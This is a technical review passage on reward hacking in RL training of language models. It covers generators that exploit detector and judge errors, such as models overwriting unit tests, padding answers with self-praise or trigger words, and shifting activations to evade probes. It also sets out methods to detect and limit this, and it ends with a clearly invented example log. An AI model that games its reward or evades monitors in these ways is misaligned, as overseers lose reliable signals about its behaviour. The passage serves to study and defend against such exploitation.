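The classifier can also receive outputs unlike anything in its training data. When every training grid ended in 1, the classifier accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 of those that ended in another number.

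| Cause | Classifier's test accuracy | Average reward in training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the labels | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Correlation in the data | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Unfamiliar outputs | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

For comparison, ordinary supervised training on the noisy data produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The classifiers' test accuracy did not help predict any of these results, because the test grids came from the same source as the training grids.

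Pang and colleagues found similar failures on real text. Experts who marked errors in translations had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked. A translation model rewarded by a detector trained on those labels put ellipses in more than three-quarters of its translations. In other runs it overused the word "conduct" or the phrase "in accordance with", so banning one token would probably have led the model to overuse another. When a summarization model was rewarded by a detector that checked whether summaries were faithful to the source articles, more than 90% of its summaries shrank to one or two tokens. The shortest summary in that detector's training data had seven tokens. The detector's accuracy was 79%, almost the same as the selector's.

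The selector's preference for common sentences seems to come from a correlation in the data. Common replies are usually safe, so the expert probably accepted them more often than average.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues give the most detailed account of which errors are harmful. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four attempts at each problem. A program can compute every answer, so they could start from a perfect detector, add one error at a time and track the true accuracy throughout.

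Some errors were false accepts, in which the detector accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one or any response that contained a chosen word. Others were false rejects, in which it rejected correct answers that contained a common formula marker or were written in English. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Detector | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
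| Perfect detector | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends close to the level reached with a perfect detector. The false rejects caused a delay because the models stopped using the rejected format and then learned arithmetic as usual.

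Even the rule against English, which at first rejected nearly every right answer, only caused a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misclassify the response. In arithmetic, such changes in wording do no harm beyond the delay, but wording is a large part of the quality of a chatbot's reply, so a chatbot that changed its wording to avoid false rejects could easily get worse.

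Training plateaued when the detector accepted answers within 10% of the correct value. By about step 50, the detector was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. All four attempts then received the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

The two words had very different effects because the models used them in different kinds of responses. When "Certainly" earned the reward, the models opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum properly. When "python" did, they wrote code followed by an invented output. In one example, the model gave −33.05 as the answer to the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637. Accuracy collapsed because training reinforced this way of answering along with the word.

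The pattern was the same across three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But Egashira and colleagues chose the errors by hand and tested only one task, so the percentages are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is with a real detector.

#### Conditional advantage

To explain the difference between the two words, they defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain the trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that response $y$ would get from a perfect detector. Then

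$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

Suppose two of four attempts are right, so the four true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is +1 if it appears only in the two right attempts, 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong attempt, and −1 if it appears only in the two wrong attempts.

They then trained 51 OLMo models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger for false accepts. Four examples show the pattern:

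| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Responses with the phrase before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that were correlated with right answers led to a plateau, whether or not they were common. Those correlated with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common and did almost no harm if they were rare. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions and never gave an answer.

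Rare, unhelpful triggers probably die out because their reward advantage is temporary. At the start, about one in five ordinary attempts succeeds, so a response with the trigger earns 1 while the others earn about 0.2 on average. This advantage shrinks as the model gets better at arithmetic, and it may be gone before a rare trigger has appeared more than a few times.

The detector's error rate before training doesn't predict how the generator will learn to exploit its errors. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the detector accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial false-accept rate, but the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. Aiming for the right answer is the safest way to be accepted when the detector accepts errors on both sides of it. If the detector accepts errors on only one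 side, aiming slightly to that side is safer, so training pushes the model towards a consistent error.

$J$ describes the detector's performance only on the responses used to measure it, and an exploitable error changes which responses the generator writes during training. In the 10% case, the false-accept rate approached 100%, so $J$ fell to about zero regardless of its initial value.

The effect also depends on the generator. A Qwen2.5 model that already followed instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the detector's error on that word had no effect. The same model reached a much lower plateau with "Certainly" than the base models did. Triggers that worked only sometimes were less harmful. When "python" triggered a false accept in 80% of cases, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit it.

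In the donation chatbot, about 85% of candidates pass the defect detectors before training, so the generator has less to gain from evading them. A repetition that goes undetected, for example because of padding, earns no more reward than a sound reply of the same kind. The strategy bonus is a more likely target, because a phrase that always triggered the strategy classifier would earn an extra point over a plain reply in any context. The share of candidates with a strategy hardly rose during training, so there is no clear sign of this exploit, though the run was short.

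### Detectors lose accuracy as the generator changes

A detector can become less accurate even if the generator doesn't exploit it. As a generator improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and the mistakes that remain are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without access to reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. That study compared different generators, and Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs.

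In one reported training run, the reward came from the model's own majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

A detector can still rank responses well after its threshold stops working. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether the answer to a problem can be derived. On the original model it was 99% accurate. After ten training runs in which the model's behaviour collapsed, it still scored derivable cases above underivable ones 92–99% of the time, but the scores had shifted so far that the average underivable case was on the "derivable" side of the original threshold. That experiment didn't use the probe as a reward, so training didn't directly reward fooling it.

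### Rubrics and judge models

Many recent training runs use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, so each criterion is in effect a small detector. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and graded the same responses with a panel of three much more capable models.

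Before training, 10.3% of the weak judge's medical verdicts were false accepts and 6.8% were false rejects. For the strong judge, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but the whole panel rejected.

| Judge and subject | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
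| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a gap that grows during training indicates exploitation, whereas a fixed bias in a judge only shifts its scores by a constant. The medical runs showed the same pattern on HealthBench, an outside test. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still improving at the end.

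In 36% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the response met only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35%, the judge credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The generator exploited these errors by producing more of the vague answers that the judge already accepted.

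Even with the strong judge, medical training made the model's answers less concise, less relevant and less accurate, though more complete. The panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but when panel members compared the responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so adding material nearly always raised the reward. A perfect judge would have given much the same rewards, so this isn't a detector error. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and the panel is made up of language models.

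Judges can also make cruder errors. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that can give responses high scores because they claim to be correct. After 600 steps of one run, all eight responses got full credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric provided no training signal for those groups. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge approved them. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

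#### How soon a generator finds a bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a generator takes to find a judge's bias. The researchers tested four known biases, each of which added 0.5 points to the reward when a response contained a particular feature. The features were certain words, a blessing, praise for the response itself and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings.

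The odds ratio for each bias, calculated from the first 60 steps, is the odds that a good response shows the favoured feature divided by the odds that a bad response does. A value below 1 means that the feature is more common in bad responses than in good ones.

| Favoured feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | step 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | step 460 |
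| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | step 116 |

The odds ratio measures much the same thing as conditional advantage, and in both experiments generators learned a bias more readily when it occurred alongside good work. Among biases that occurred alongside bad work, rare triggers disappeared in the arithmetic task, but self-praise became dominant in the other experiment after more than 450 steps.

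The design of the reward probably explains this. In the arithmetic task, a right answer already received the full reward, so adding the trigger didn't increase it. Here the 0.5 points were added to the reward for quality, so self-praise still raised the total after the model had learned to answer well. The persuasion-strategy bonus in Shi and colleagues' table is also added in this way. A short run that shows no exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a longer one would be safe.

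Once exploitation began, the favoured feature usually became at least 40 percentage points more common in 100 steps. The format spread more slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time even when asked to. Exploitation could also leave the model worse than it was before training. The model trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the model trained without a bias.

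### The KL penalty and frozen detectors

The KL penalty offers some protection against the exploitation of detector errors, but mostly against strange text. If the generator always wrote one particular response, to which the original model gave probability $p$, its divergence from the original model would be $\log(1/p)$. For a response of 20 tokens that each had a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is 138. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 13.8 reward points, which is enough to rule out most gibberish.

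For the stock sentence with a probability of 0.1%, the divergence is 6.9 and the penalty is 0.69 points, less than the one extra point the sentence earns, so the generator still gains by writing it. The penalty is therefore weakest against the selector's error, a preference for text to which the original model already gave a high probability.

Divergence also doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Shi and colleagues' final chatbot had a divergence of 12.59 at its best checkpoint. Assuming they measured divergence in the usual direction, that is almost twice the divergence of a generator that writes only the stock sentence. A limit strict enough to exclude that generator would also have excluded their best model.

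The experiments also suggest that a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent exploitation. All the translation models that overused ellipses were trained with one. In another translation experiment, Pang and colleagues found that repetition remained a problem even with a large coefficient, because the reward model had seen few repetitive translations and didn't penalise them. They also cite a finding that a larger coefficient doesn't improve the true quality reached at a given distance from the original model, and only changes how quickly training reaches that distance, much as stopping earlier would. Wang and colleagues also describe their training objective as including a KL penalty.

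A larger coefficient can still help when the intended differences in reward are much bigger than the detector's biases. With $\beta=0.5$, a four-point reward gap between sound and defective replies would remove nearly all the defects the detector catches, while the stock sentence would stay at 0.7%. However, the builder would have to know roughly how large the biases are, and a defective reply that the detector wrongly passes can score the full four points higher than one it flags.

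Another possible defence is to run the detector on a frozen model, as Prasad and colleagues did with their hallucination probes. But the generator can still write text that any fixed detector, including these probes, misjudges. The selector, the dialogue metrics and the Sudoku classifiers were all separate from the generators that exploited them.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests frozen reward models in simulated control tasks and small artificial environments. Freezing was enough to prevent exploitation where the reward model had already captured the true goal, but in an environment where it hadn't, the learner exploited the reward and its performance collapsed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that rewarded a language model's confidence in its own answers. The generator exploited a frozen scorer after about 100 steps. A scorer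 that changed with the generator lasted for all 150 steps of the run, although similar scorers collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

Even so, rewards from frozen probes reduced hallucinations in Prasad and colleagues' experiment. The reward probes also picked equally good corrections whether they used the trained model's activations or the original model's, so 360 steps of training had not noticeably distorted the activations. The reward included scores for legibility and staying on topic, which blocked some easy ways to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes in this case, but they accept that more training could change that. More broadly, training against a detector may teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up.

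## Checking a training run for detector errors and limiting the harm

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. They penalised overwriting with probes and judge models, but the model still learned to do it in most runs. Simulated detectors that made random errors and were right only 70% or 90% of the time worked at least as well. A builder therefore has to look for exploitable errors before, during and after the run.

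### Before training

The first test needs no training. The builder writes some obviously bad replies, such as a copy of the user's last message or the same polite sentence for every context, and scores them with the detector. In Deriu and colleagues' experiments, replies that copied the conversation scored higher than human replies in 12 of the 18 combinations of metric and dataset.

The next step is to train a throwaway copy of the generator on the detector reward alone, without a KL penalty, and read the replies it converges on. A fixed reply, a template or copied text suggests a detector error. Different runs can expose different errors, so it helps to repeat the test a few times. For the donation chatbot, some test conversations should continue with the generator's own replies, so that the repetition detector can flag a sentence that recurs at every turn.

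A test that finds no errors is only weak evidence that the detector is safe. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of test on three leading reward models, training a generator for three times as many steps as gave the best results. People confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse reply in only 18–24% of the resulting examples. The generator often wrote good replies with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

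A more targeted search found far more errors. Bukharin and colleagues rewarded the throwaway generator with

$$R_1-\lambda R_2,$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under test, $R_2$ is the score from a second reward model, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. This reward applied only when $R_1$ was above the average for ordinary replies to the same prompt. The generator therefore looked for replies that the first model liked and the second disliked. People confirmed 79–100% of these examples. One reward model gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the third to replies without punctuation.

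For the donation chatbot, a judge model could serve as the second detector. The search would return replies that pass the word-overlap rule but that the judge labels repetitive. It would miss any error that both detectors make.

Two baseline runs show how much the labels contribute. In the first, the builder shuffles the candidates' labels within each turn but still gives the human response its reward of 10. If the generator improves as much as it does with unshuffled labels, the improvement comes from the human responses or some other part of training. In the second, the builder rewards only a surface feature, such as ending with a question. If that works equally well, the detector may be rewarding little more than that feature.

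### During training

The most important measurement is a *trusted check*, a more reliable judgement than the detector's. For a chatbot, people usually rate a fresh sample of replies every few updates, without knowing which version wrote them. The builder plots the average human rating beside the detector reward. If the reward keeps rising while the rating stays flat or falls, the generator may be exploiting the detector.

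People should also label some flagged and some passed replies from the current generator so that the builder can recalculate both error rates. A falling $J$ means the detector is becoming less useful as a reward. Wong and colleagues' probe found 68% of the hallucinations in its training data. When it monitored a model learning to write biographies, it found only about 30% of the hallucinations that spread during the run.

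Some warning signs need no human labels:

| Measurement | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Median reply length | Steady growth, or a drift towards the length limit |
| Distinct sentences per 100 replies | A steady fall |
| Most frequent sentences across all conversations | One sentence spreads into unrelated contexts |
| Share of each label | One label approaches 0% or 100% |
| Groups in which every candidate gets the same reward | A rising share, which leaves less to learn from |

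Gupta and Joshi advise against using entropy, a measure of how spread out the generator's word choices are, as a sign that training is healthy. Counting repeated sentences is a more direct check.

The builder should also read replies from the top reward level, since exploitation raises rewards. Wang and colleagues similarly dated the start of exploitation in their experiments to the step where the detector reward had diverged from the trusted reward and the favoured feature had become common among the highest-scoring replies. Late replies are best read beside early ones, because a single reply with a stock sentence can look good on its own.

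### After training

The builder should compare the trained generator with the original generator plus a filter. If people don't prefer the trained version, the builder can keep the filter and avoid the risks of training. A trained version without the filter is also worth testing.

People should then rate qualities that no detector covers, such as whether the reply answers the user's question. A drop in these ratings shows that the generator got worse at something the reward didn't measure. General benchmarks can miss this damage. One of Wang and colleagues' models learned to praise its own answers, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But its score on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

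The last check is to score the replies with a detector that wasn't used in training. If scores improve on the training detector but not on the new one, the training detector has probably lost accuracy. Agreement between them is less informative, because the same replies can mislead both. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, but the accuracy of three other judges also fell by 30–34%. The generator had learned to add explanations and justifications that misled all of them.

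### How well the remedies work

Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false accepts during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No study had shown that a single remedy could handle random errors, exploitable errors and other systematic errors together. For example, researchers had not tested the corrections for known error rates against exploitable false accepts.

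#### Retraining the detector

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the errors they found to the reward model's training data. They marked each bad reply as worse than an ordinary reply to the same prompt, so they needed no new human labels. After two rounds, their search no longer found errors. Generators trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before.

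The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. In a test where a larger reward model defined true quality, the process mainly kept the generator's results from declining later and raised its best result only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so the benchmark would hardly have shown the improvement.

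Retraining a detector fixes only the errors that the search finds. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which researchers retrained a judge on short strings that had fooled it. Retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found strings that fooled the retrained judge 9–31% of the time.

Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on outputs from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model never learned to overwrite the tests. When they reordered the training data, the probe still suppressed overwriting, but the model's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did, rules out this kind of evasion.

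#### Structural checks

Gupta and Joshi describe a structural check that closed one loophole. Models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the original checker tested only the predicted answers, so models listed the answers instead of finding the rule. A stricter checker that tested structurally equivalent versions of the problem kept the detector reward close to the true reward throughout training.

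The donation chatbot's developers could withhold the persuasion bonus from any sentence that appears in more than, say, 2% of recent replies. This would stop a stock sentence from spreading word for word, but it wouldn't stop paraphrases of it.

#### Several detectors together

Leading judge models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine of them together provided about as much information as two independent judges. They reviewed two studies of better ways to combine judges, and neither study tested its method during reinforcement learning.

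Bukharin and colleagues compared their retrained reward model with two ensembles, one that averaged the scores of several reward models and one that also subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. Training was more stable with the retrained model than with either ensemble. Disagreement between the reward models was almost uncorrelated with quality on ordinary replies (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on replies from the targeted search. Disagreement is therefore more useful for choosing strange replies to inspect than for penalizing every reply.

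#### Occasional trusted checks

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a perfect detector supplies the rewards in some training steps. Using it once every 10 steps meant that runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, and they ended up close to the accuracy reached with perfect rewards throughout. Preventing collapse required using the perfect detector every 2 steps.

In most cases, the models still learned to trigger the false accepts. Once every response contained the trigger, the faulty detector gave every response the same reward, so it no longer affected training. The models then learned only from the steps with trusted rewards. In a chatbot, the repeated trigger phrase may itself be the defect, so the trusted check has to penalise it.

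The amount of labelling depends on the size of the run. Egashira and colleagues generated 256 responses per step for 500 steps, so checking every 2 steps requires 64,000 trusted judgements. In a run the size of DialGAIL's, checking every second conversation would mean labelling about 1,700 candidates. An expert as fast as Shi and colleagues' could do this in less than five hours. The right interval for dialogue could be quite different, though, because Egashira and colleagues tested only arithmetic.

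The choice of what to check also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained on its own majority answers. Getting correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random.

#### Repairing the data

Some errors are easier to fix at their source. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, checking 16 sample programs per task predicted which incomplete unit tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false accepts. For wrong answer keys, only rechecking the answers worked.

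The mix of prompts also affects whether a model learns to exploit the reward. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, all the unmonitored runs on hard problems learned to overwrite the tests, but only 60% of those on easier problems did. Their calculation for a detector with 90% accuracy suggests this is because easier problems make honest attempts more rewarding. In that calculation, overwriting the tests earned an average reward of 0.8, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25.

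#### Stopping early and changing the penalty

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, but it works only if the generator improves before it starts exploiting detector errors and the builder notices the exploitation in time. A stronger KL penalty can also suppress exploitation, but in the coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), it did so largely by preventing useful change, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

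The strength of the detector's penalty is another trade-off. With weak or infrequent penalties, Wong and colleagues' models still learned to overwrite the tests. With the strongest penalties, which grew in proportion to the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving wrong answers that evaded the detector. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them stopped the models from shifting their activations to evade probes, but not from exploiting errors that the probes already had. It brought no benefit with judge models.

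Wong and colleagues recommend a low threshold, which catches more exploitation but also raises more false alarms. That makes sense when one undetected exploit can take over the whole run. A low threshold is riskier for the donation chatbot, because most of the extra flags would probably be wrong.

A builder who wants to keep using a detector as a monitor should avoid building it directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares this method with using detectors as rewards. The detectors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of exploiting responses after being used as rewards, but flagged none after being built into the loss.

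#### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found the studies hard to compare because few described their detectors in enough detail. Their reporting protocol asks for:

- the detector's exact version and settings, and a separate description of the grader used for the final evaluation
- both error rates, or $J$ with an interval, measured on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training
- separate tests of false accepts and false rejects, and deliberate attempts to fool any detector that is itself a model
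- a trusted reward beside the training reward, with results for the best and final checkpoints and for several random seeds
- more than one model family, baselines with random and format-only rewards, and test questions published after the models' training data
- results by category, checked reference labels, and the detector's individual verdicts

### Automatic detection of exploitation

Reading training logs by hand takes time, so researchers have begun to automate it. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that receives the prompts, responses, scores and grading criteria from a run, but not the trusted reward. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses which feature the generator might be exploiting, measures how often that feature occurs, and narrows down when it began to spread.

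They tested it on six runs with a known bias planted in the judge. The best version found exploitation in all six, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from one run in which a favoured format spread slowly. General-purpose coding agents were off by an average of 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Every run in this comparison contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

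*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary language models can recognise exploitation in individual responses. On 5,021 examples from six datasets, the best model had an AUC of 0.962. It correctly classified 95% of examples involving style, such as padding an answer. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks with tools than on the other examples.

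The best model wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean responses and the weakest flagged 35%. Early in a run, when exploitation is still rare, most flags would therefore be false alarms. This makes these tools better for choosing which responses a person should read than for stopping a run automatically.

Older methods rely more on already having a trusted measurement. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for detecting reward hacking in games and simulated robots, but some of its detectors need a measurement of the true objective to compare with the training reward.

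*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator meant to predict, before the main run, when a model will start exploiting its reward. The paper defines this onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the reward. The simulator learns from a few small runs how a reward for a behaviour on one prompt changes behaviour on others. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%. Estimating the median from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs.

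The onset of exploitation depended on the number of responses per prompt and the order of the prompts, as well as the initial rate of exploitation. Starting with easy problems made exploitation start earlier, possibly because it left the hard problems, which had few honest successes, for the end. Orderings that Deng and colleagues selected with the simulator delayed exploitation by 96.6% on average. They also raised accuracy just before onset by a relative 4.7%, which makes early stopping more worthwhile. However, the simulator needs a detector that can already recognise the exploit, so it can't warn of an unknown one.

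### Example of a failing run

The following invented log shows a longer run of the donation chatbot with Shi and colleagues' reward values. The human rating is an average over 50 replies, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the share of recent candidates that contain the sentence "Every child deserves a bright future."

| Conversations | Detector reward | "Strategy" label | Flagged | Human rating | Stock sentence |
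|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 50% | 15% | 3.4 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2.08 | 56% | 12% | 3.5 | 1% |
| 40 | 2.22 | 66% | 11% | 3.5 | 6% |
| 60 | 2.46 | 82% | 9% | 3.4 | 31% |
| 80 | 2.73 | 93% | 5% | 2.9 | 78% |

At the start, the builder saves the original generator and measures both error rates of every detector. After 20 conversations, the detector reward has risen, but the change in the human rating is too small to distinguish from noise. The builder can save a checkpoint and continue the run.

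After 40 conversations, the rating is still flat and the stock sentence is six times as common as at the previous check. The builder should pause, read the replies that contain the sentence, delete it from each one, and run the strategy classifier again. If the "strategy" label usually disappears and people see no real persuasion in the sentence, the classifier has an exploitable error.

If the run has continued to 60 conversations, the builder should stop it and return to the checkpoint from conversation 20. People then label a few hundred replies with and without the sentence, and the builder retrains the classifier on those labels. Before restarting the run, the builder trains another throwaway generator against the new classifier to see which sentence spreads next.

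By conversation 80, the human rating has fallen, but nearly four in five replies already contain the sentence. Lowering the learning rate or raising the KL penalty at this point would mostly leave the damage in place. The builder should discard this generator and keep its replies as test cases for the next detector.
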